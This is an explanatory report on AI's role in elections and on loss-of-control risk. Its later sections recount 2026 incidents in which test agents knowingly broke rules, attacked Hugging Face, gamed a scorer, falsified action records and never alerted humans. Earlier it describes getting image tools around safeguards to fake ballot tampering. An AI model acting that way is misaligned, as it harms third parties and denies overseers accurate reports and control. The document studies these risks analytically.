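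Overall, the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They left fewer falsehoods unchallenged than ordinary search engines did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results left more. This suggests that chatbots are slightly better than what people had before and that summaries are worse. But the test had only thirty questions, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked the falsehood in each one. A rumour that nobody has checked would be harder for a chatbot to correct.

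AI summaries may matter more than the AI tools voters choose to use, because people see the summaries without asking for them. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details in an AI summary. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported these figures in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

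A chatbot's mistake may come from a page that someone planted deliberately. Pro-Kremlin websites publish large numbers of articles, and researchers worry that some governments are trying to corrupt AI answers this way. American campaigns also try to influence AI answers, by milder means. Run for Something, a left-wing group, offers a service that tracks what models write about candidates and recommends ways to change it. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, who runs a similar effort on the right.

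### Fabricated pictures, voices and videos

Anyone can now describe a scene and get a realistic picture of it. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested AI tools' safeguards against election misinformation between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false written claims about rigged elections. Yet every tool the researchers tried produced convincing fake media, including a picture of someone stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots, most chatbots failed to recognise them, even fakes they had made themselves.

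Some of the refusals were easy to get around. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image tool, to show someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. They gave that picture to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, and it did. By October, ChatGPT was answering such requests with cartoons, while Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures.

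The tests show that fakes are easy to make, but this was largely true before AI too. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that the magazine *WIRED* had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. They found that 39 involved no attempt to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that each of the other 39 deceptions could have been produced without AI, using actors or photo editors, for no more than a few hundred dollars.

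Many people who make misleading political content still don't use AI. In India, someone edited a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi to remove the word "not", so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Researchers call such crude edits cheap fakes. Among the falsehoods about the 2024 American election that the News Literacy Project collected, cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

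The most famous deepfake of that campaign was a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have made a similar recording. The regulators who imposed a $6 million fine were enforcing rules that applied with or without AI.

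Kapoor and Narayanan's study has two weaknesses. The database contains only cases that journalists noticed, so it would miss a fake that fooled everyone. The study also prices the fakes one at a time, which understates what AI changes, because a few hundred dollars per video is affordable for one video but prohibitive for ten thousand. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply with a separate argument, probably their best, that the ten thousand videos would find few viewers.

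They do accept that AI has created one new danger, the "liar's dividend". Once people know that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on tape can claim the recording is fake. This requires no deepfake, so counting deepfakes can't measure it.

### Why cheap falsehoods may find few believers

A falsehood can change minds only if someone produces it and people see it, pay attention to it and believe it. AI has cut the cost of producing falsehoods to almost nothing, but it helps less with the other steps. A new account has no followers, however well its posts are written, and people do not have more time to read when the number of posts doubles.

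Demand also limits how much AI adds to misinformation. People look for stories that suit what they already think, so a lie about a candidate mostly reaches people who already dislike her. They may enjoy it and pass it on, but they weren't going to vote for her anyway. This also explains why cheap fakes work, because a willing audience does not inspect the picture closely. Kapoor and Narayanan say their reasoning best fits polarised countries with close races, where both sides already reach voters equally well. It is weaker where one party can suddenly reach far more people than the other.

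Research on ordinary campaigning supports them. The 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion, but *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a review of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how people voted in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no change in turnout, knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

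Felix Simon and Sacha Altay had argued in 2023, with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, that more plentiful and more convincing AI misinformation would change little. The 2024 elections supported their argument. They accept that people can change their minds, but say it is difficult to persuade those who distrust the messenger. People believed almost at once that Russia had invaded Ukraine, for example, because they trusted the many sources that agreed about it.

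Deepfakes may do damage even when they change no votes. One researcher told PolitiFact that they seemed to have been effective at stirring up hostility between parties and cementing false impressions of candidates.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes, which is that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious because hiding it could get them sued or damage their reputations. But these risks don't deter a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous account.

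### The American midterms of 2026

Spending on AI-made political advertisements in the United States rose sharply between the 2024 and 2026 elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found about $50,000 worth of them in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua reported that by early October 2026 the project had found 220, worth more than $137 million, and considered that figure too low. After the vote on 3 November, the project put the spending at $187 million or more, over 90% of it in support of Republicans. That is still only about 1% of what the whole 2024 cycle cost.

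The advertisements apparently had little effect. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes strategists from both parties who thought them forgettable or not decisive. Many were deliberately absurd, such as one that put the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse labelled "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". Others were nastier. One showed El-Sayed laughing at cards reading "Death to America".

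Several candidates who used AI advertisements lost, including Ken Paxton, who ran for the Senate in Texas. But they might have lost by more without the advertisements, and Paxton had won his primary after supporters released one showing his Republican rival dancing with a Democrat. The strategists' verdict is an impression. Measuring the effect would take an experiment comparing voters who saw the advertisements with similar voters who did not. The midterms so far fit the sceptics' predictions, but they are a weak test of them.

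Even so, about 61% of Americans told pollsters at the University of California San Diego that they were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist in Texas, expects that by 2028 people will be unable to tell AI advertisements from others.

### Crowds of invented people

Operators run coordinated campaigns partly to get around the difficulty of distributing a message. They create many accounts or invented authors, each with a name and a history, and have them spread the same message or agree with one another so that readers think many people hold the view. Platforms used to catch such networks partly because the accounts repeated the same text, but a language model can word every post differently. The former Facebook employee Frances Haugen told Xinhua that operators can keep tweaking a post until some versions get past the platform's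 moderators.

In October 2026, OpenAI described a recent case in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write articles under their names. They tried to place almost 100 false stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy was authentic "to the point where it was being published by legitimate outlets", as Ahmed reports. The operatives did not need to build an audience because the outlets already had readers.

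Before AI, states could run this kind of operation by paying people who wrote good English. AI saves them those wages and helps them avoid the language mistakes that give an operation away, so it probably adds more here than it does to a single fake video. It is unknown whether AI also helps these operations persuade more people. OpenAI could see this operation because the Iranians used its product, which would not have been the case if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

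### What makes a model persuasive

The sceptics' evidence is weakest on conversations with chatbots, because most of the campaign research concerns advertisements and messages that people can ignore. A chatbot can answer each objection a person raises. Two large sets of experiments, both involving the UK government's AI Security Institute, have measured how such conversations affect people's opinions.

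*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change remained.

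The researchers then looked for the source of the effect. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each individual, and Steinhauser expects campaigns to try this with advertisements. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had received different further training differed by 3.5 points.

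Reward modelling also made AI more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. During a conversation, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A company's safeguards on its best model therefore cannot prevent other people from obtaining persuasive AI.

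The most effective instruction was to give the person facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive, and it also did better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

But the claims became less reliable. Overall, 81% were accurate, but for the newer version of GPT-4o the share was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% when it used other strategies. A model pushed to produce many facts apparently runs out of accurate ones. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Anyone who trains a model to persuade may therefore spread misinformation unintentionally,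 which makes it harder to tell an honest mistake from deliberate deception.

### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 experiments left open whether a skilled person would do just as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants were not told whether they were writing to a person or a machine. In three of the experiments they discussed British policy, and a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

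| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion against the control group | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Some of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, which could have been due to chance, and the AI in the same experiment still beat them by 4.1 points. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

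Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It produced replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that its lead might be smaller in spoken conversation, where long replies take time to say, but Hackenburg and colleagues have tested only text.

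The study found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people felt the persuader had lied. False claims were also about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. Listeners are therefore a poor safeguard against false claims, so accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and runs the model.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more. The effect therefore extends to people's actions as well as their survey answers, though a pound they have just received is easy to give away.

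The effects then faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a new donation test about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

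### From one conversation to an electorate

These results are compatible with a tiny effect on an election. Suppose that a conversation moves opinion by 10 points, 1% of voters have one and half the effect lasts until election day. The average shift across all voters is:

10 points × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 points

The next table varies the share of voters who have such a conversation. The last column assumes that about a seventh of the effect lasts instead of half, based roughly on what remained after several months in the 2026 experiments.

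| Voters who have the conversation | Average shift if half the effect lasts | Average shift if a seventh lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005 points | 0.001 points |
| 1% | 0.05 points | 0.014 points |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 0.14 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |

Raising exposure from 0.1% to 50% multiplies the estimated effect of AI persuasion by 500, while changing how much of the effect lasts alters the estimate by a factor of only 3.5. Two people can therefore accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether AI persuasion matters, if they assume different audience sizes.

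Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.24 percentage points. If shifts in opinion turned directly into votes, a shift of 0.05 points would change the gap between two candidates by 0.1 points, since one loses what the other gains. That would not have been enough to change the result, but with 10% of voters exposed, even the smaller shift would have been enough. However, opinions on a policy are easier to move than votes, and two campaigns with equally good models would partly cancel each other out. Some of the people exposed would also have heard the same arguments from a canvasser or a friend, so AI would add only part of the shift.

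How much exposure is realistic depends on who does the persuading. A campaign that contacts strangers will struggle to interest 1% of them in a 14-minute written argument about policy. That was the median length in the 2026 experiments on opinion, which paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own results in 2025. But hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so the companies that run the chatbots already have an audience. An ordinary chatbot is not instructed to win arguments, so 10 points is too high for everyday use, but a company that changed its chatbot's instructions could reach a large part of the electorate at once.

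### What company leaders and their critics make of it

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that one of his greatest concerns was the ability of models to manipulate people through one-to-one, interactive disinformation, with an election due the following year. The election passed without the disaster many expected, which is evidence against his timing, but experiments since then have supported his concern about that ability. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its main safety framework. Altman's recent statements have been more about the pace of development, and Amodei's September essay, which Altman endorsed, omits misinformation from its opening list of risks. This doesn't prove that Altman has changed his mind, but OpenAI clearly gives the subject lower priority than it once did.

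Amodei fears propaganda mainly as a tool of dictators. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argues that models far more powerful than today's could probably brainwash many people if they knew their daily lives and influenced them for months or years. The small effect of personalisation in the 2025 experiments and the rapid fading of effects found in 2026 are evidence against this, but not strong evidence, because those experiments tested brief contact with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues say repeated conversations still need to be studied. A dictator can also silence the other side, whereas the sceptics' case rests largely on elections in which voters hear both sides.

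Hooker, who ranks misinformation above extinction as a concern, wants the debate tied to evidence. She told NDTV that Altman had thought GPT-2, a model from 2019, too dangerous to release, and that it now seems "like a quaint memory". But Kapoor and Narayanan note that fear of misinformation was one of OpenAI's main reasons for holding GPT-2 back, so if the episode discredits warnings about new models, it also discredits the warning about misinformation that she takes seriously. Her claim that misinformation from AI already exists is better supported, though how much harm it adds is less certain.

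Those who call fears about AI's effect on elections overblown have been more accurate so far. Linzer and Harper (2025) warn in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the absence of catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". Most of the 2026 persuasion experiments used models that did not exist in 2024, which gives their warning some support. The midterms also supported the sceptics, at least on advertisements. Neither election shows what would happen if a persuasive chatbot reached a tenth of the voters, because there is no evidence that one did.

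LeCun expects AI to protect people from manipulation by other AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks down the argument he made on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. He argues that an AI trying to persuade someone will first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as intelligent and will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that new methods of attack will meet new defences, as they always have, and that nobody will keep a decisive lead because advances spread quickly through the industry.

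The chatbots' performance against foreign propaganda gives LeCun some support, and an assistant, unlike a person, can check claims as fast as another AI can make them. But the chatbots' failure to recognise fake pictures counts against him. Spam is also easier to filter than misinformation, because hardly anyone wants spam, whereas people often welcome false stories that confirm their views and might switch off an assistant that kept objecting to such stories.

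His argument also depends on the assistant serving its user's interests. Most people would get their assistant from one of a few companies, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that those who control the best models could decide which positions they argue for. LeCun favours open models that anyone can adapt, which would make it easier to find an assistant that no single company controls. But many people would probably still use whichever one came with their phone. If its maker or a government wanted to influence them, it could do so through an assistant they already trusted and talked to every day.

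## What loss of control means and what the 2026 incidents show

People use "loss of control" for anything from a program that cheats at chess to the end of human rule, and part of the disagreement over the 2026 incidents is about where in that range they belong. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy specialist called the term "poorly defined to date". It does not cover an assistant that quietly promotes its maker's opinions, because somebody still controls that assistant.

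### Grades of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts under Bengio, limits the term "loss of control" to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition excludes ordinary misbehaviour. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring how AI systems seek power, also excludes single forbidden acts in controlled settings. Everyday usage is looser and covers at least five different situations.

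| What happens | Example | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its instructions | An agent with orders to beat a chess program tampers with the game | Discard the result |
| An agent leaves its test environment | An agent in a hacking test reaches the computers of a real company | Close the opening and repair the damage |
| The developer cannot stop the agents for a time | Agents keep breaking into systems while the developer is unaware of it or lacks the means to end it | Find the agents and cut off their access, at some cost |
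| Nobody can ever regain control | No real case; AI systems would have to survive every attempt to shut them down | None |
| People gradually hand over decisions | An institution relies on AI until its staff can no longer do the work or overrule the system | Possible, but harder the longer it goes on |

The strict definition starts to apply in the third row, where recovery becomes extremely costly. The difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" is crucial for emergency planning, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on it. The paper adds that even a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since people might survive with no say over their future.

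*Signals in the Noise* explains how Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sorts events by the damage they do. A "deviation" causes harm, but not on a national scale. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. Every incident that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 was at most a deviation.

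The gradual handover in the last row is called passive loss of control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), competition and trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions, without any system having to resist them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers a gradual loss of control more likely than a sudden one. Passive loss of control is also the version closest to the concerns of critics like Gebru, who object to people trusting faulty products. Most warnings of catastrophe are about active loss of control, in which AI systems work around human oversight.

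### The argument for catastrophe

The argument has four premises: AI systems will become capable enough to take control away from people, some will pursue goals nobody intended, oversight will fail to catch or stop them, and the damage will be impossible to undo.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a longer version of the argument with six premises, including that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. He makes each premise conditional on the ones before it and considers whether they will hold by 2070. The most careful recent critique, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), targets Carlsmith's version.

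The conclusion depends on all four premises, so moderate disagreements about each one compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at a 41% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each 50% arrives at about 6%. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about particular premises, but they can't settle what the right probabilities are.

### The attack on Hugging Face

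On 7 July 2026, OpenAI let its researchers restart hacking tests it had paused because of a security problem. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program using only a known flaw, then retrieve a secret code to prove it succeeded. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them found it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and others soon replied.

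OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

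The models write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators could read it. Saying that an agent "knew" or "expected" something is shorthand for what that text contains. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the secret codes, but they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its code in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

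The investigation found that many of the agents had written that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings contradict Fortune (2026), which had said in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may be right that the agents had no wish to do damage.

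A few agents held back. One refused to join after concluding the activity was malicious. Another asked the group whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

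The attack faded after about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended those agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. On 30 July, it announced that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the incidents went back to April, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

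Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counted six affected runs across the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. When a company runs tests on this scale, even behaviour this rare will occur several times. The consequences included access to live company data, malicious software in a public place and a break-in to a company's network, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*.

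The cause seems to have been more mundane than at OpenAI. Valverde (2026) explains in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* that a configuration error had left internet access on, and that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Anthropic said the models had not deliberately tried to escape. If so, these cases are better evidence of careless testing than of models with goals of their own. Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry, though they show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

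### Whether AI will become capable enough

In his interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun answered the first premise by arguing that human-level AI will arrive gradually, not in a single event. He said researchers will build weak versions first and improve them step by step, so each new system will be only a little more capable than those they already know how to handle.

This is a good objection to stories in which a harmless program becomes all-powerful overnight. But gradual progress helps only if people learn to manage the systems at least as fast as the systems improve. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI agents could not operate independently for as long as loss of control would require. They failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to obstacles. Five months later, some of OpenAI's agents worked for days, divided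 the labour and passed on notes when their time was running out. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone.

The same agents also made striking mistakes. They spent days trying to deceive a scorer that was not in use. They tried to predict when their working environments would restart, but the patterns they announced were based on thin evidence and were wrong. They never worked out how to erase what was already in their records. Their success against Hugging Face depended partly on luck, because one agent had found working passwords, or their equivalent, exposed on the internet.

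The February assessment underestimated how long agents could keep working and how well they could work together, but its broader conclusion still holds. The report said that a system would need to combine many abilities, including evading oversight and defeating attempts to regain control, reliably and over long periods in the real world. The July agents combined several of these abilities for a few days, which is far short of taking control from people who know about the attack and are fighting back.

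### Whether it will pursue unintended goals

LeCun also rejects the second premise. He says that the wish to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence, so an AI system will have it only if someone builds it in. He says engineers will give future systems explicit objectives and limits that the systems cannot ignore.

Current models are not built that way. Developers reward behaviour that scores well and then find out what the model has learned. ExploitGym's instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw, yet hundreds of them spent days looking for ways around that rule. LeCun could answer that this is a problem with language models, which he considers the wrong route to advanced AI. That would be a reason to trust a future design, but companies are giving more and more autonomy to current models.

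Thorstad accepts that AI systems may pick up some unintended goals, but he disputes the argument that this would lead to catastrophe. That argument usually relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power, money and survival are useful for almost any goal, so almost any intelligent agent will seek them. Thorstad points out that this conflates the claims that power may help with many goals, that many agents may therefore seek some power, and that many may seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The argument depends on the last claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the weaker two. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

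Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, defines the power of a situation *s* roughly as follows:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R is the reward the agent gets for being in the situation now, and V is the total reward it can get from there if it acts as well as possible. The formula averages over the goals the agent might have. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents, and the fraction stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A situation therefore has high power if it is a good starting point for many goals. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a precise sense, situations with more options have at least as much power for most goals. Being switched off leaves no options, so staying on is better for most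 goals.

The proof works by counting. In a simplified case, an agent can end up in any one of six states, one of which is "off", and cares only about where it ends up. If we randomly assign each state a different reward, "off" gets the highest reward one time in six, so an agent with randomly chosen goals would prefer to stay on five times out of six.

Thorstad replies by replacing "off" with what he calls Dreamland, ten harmless internal states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. Ten of the fifteen possible states are now in Dreamland, so by the same method an agent with random goals would choose to go there two times out of three. If the proof is a good guide to behaviour, people can solve the problem by offering AI agents a Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because any sensible agent would see the ten states as much the same, then counting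 states is not a good guide to behaviour. Either way, developers do not choose goals at random, and how an agent would act with shuffled values is little evidence of how it will act with the values it has.

This is a strong objection to the mathematical argument, but Thorstad is less convincing about actual models. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that language models understand human values well enough not to pursue a goal regardless of the harm. But some of the July agents also gave correct moral reasons and then carried on with the attack, so a sensible answer to an ethical question is weak evidence of what a model will do after two days of failing at a task.

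Still, the incident supports his distinction between seeking some power and seeking a catastrophic amount. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period, though they had no time to check the results closely. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as seeking, more broadly, computers or passwords that the group could share. These agents sought power as a means to something else. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own test, and it seems to have lost interest when others found no connection. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that any agent aimed to rule over people.

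The agents may also have worked together for a simpler reason. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents, so they may have treated messages from strangers as legitimate requests. This question was outside the scope of the investigation. If this explanation is right, the agents applied a useful habit where nobody wanted it. That is easier to fix than a general tendency to seek power, but it can do just as much damage.

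### Whether oversight will fail

Huang treats failures like these as an engineering problem, in which companies find out why a product broke and make the next version safer. OpenAI's response to the July attack fits that description. The plan in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes stricter limits on network access, more monitoring and automated reading of the models' written reasoning. The company also says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

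The agents' behaviour also supports Huang's view. They often tried to evade automatic security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. The agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, so a monitor reading it in real time would probably have alerted people within hours.

OpenAI had already tried to fix the problem. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 26 June, some gained administrator access to the internal software store. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage, which prompted a security investigation. OpenAI paused several tests, worked on the flaw and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which wiped the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were communicating again through a different opening. The engineers had dealt with one security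 flaw, but the agents still tended to look for others. OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

Detection was slow as well. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only when it asked for stolen credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been. Anthropic took up to three months to discover its breaches, and GovTech reports that the three organisations had not noticed them either.

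Reading the models' reasoning may not keep working either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and that training which punishes bad behaviour can teach a model to produce text that escapes monitoring. The July agents also learned to falsify parts of the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined. All were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators said they might have missed subtler ones.

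The investigation itself shows, on a small scale, how people can gradually come to rely on the judgement of the systems they are supposed to oversee. Three people could not read 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word-parts long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This was a sensible choice, and they were open about it, but the model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case in which it lied, but said they might not have been able to tell.

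Huang is probably right that engineers could have prevented each of these failures, but engineering problems can still be dangerous when nobody solves them in time.

### Whether people could undo the damage

The fourth premise has the least evidence. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and removed the agents from its systems. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The models ran on computers OpenAI controlled, so an agent stopped when its run ended.

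To survive a shutdown, an AI system would have to run somewhere else, which is difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The July agents ran into a similar obstacle when Hugging Face rejected some of their attempts to open accounts because it took them for bots. In at least one laboratory experiment, a model copied files to new servers after researchers told it the files were its own. But the researchers had given it the opportunity, and nobody was trying to stop it.

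Those who accept the premise can reply that an AI system can do lasting harm without running forever. It could release private data that nobody can take back, or damage equipment that takes years to replace. This is true, but most such harm, though severe, would not end human control. To end it permanently, a system would have to keep defeating people who knew about it and had strong reasons to fight it. The July attack lasted a few days, and most of the agents were gone before their victim locked them out.

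| Premise | The attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Capable enough | Partly: days of joint work and a major break-in, but many basic errors | Enough to break into real organisations |
| Unintended goals | Yes, in the sense that agents knowingly broke the rules; no sign of a wish to rule people | Doubtful, if Anthropic's account is right |
| Oversight fails | Yes, after weeks of warning signs | Yes, for up to three months |
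| Damage cannot be undone | No | No |

These results are worrying mainly because of the third row. They do not show how close anyone is to a catastrophe, because researchers have not agreed on what approaching one would look like. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that existing studies do not establish which combination of warning signs would mean a system is nearing loss of control, and which signs are isolated failures in particular tests.

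### How far the test conditions explain the incidents

Sceptics can fairly object that these were unusual situations. In both cases, AI agents broke into computers after people had set them to do so. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack, and it had given many of them impossible tasks. Anthropic's tests had internet access that they should not have had.

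But nobody had told them to break into these ones, and doing so went against their instructions, as they acknowledged in their own reasoning. The missing filters explain why nothing blocked the OpenAI agents, but not why they tried. Impossible tasks are also common outside laboratories. An agent asked to recover a deleted file, or to get a refund from a company that has refused one, may face the same choice between reporting failure and breaking a rule.

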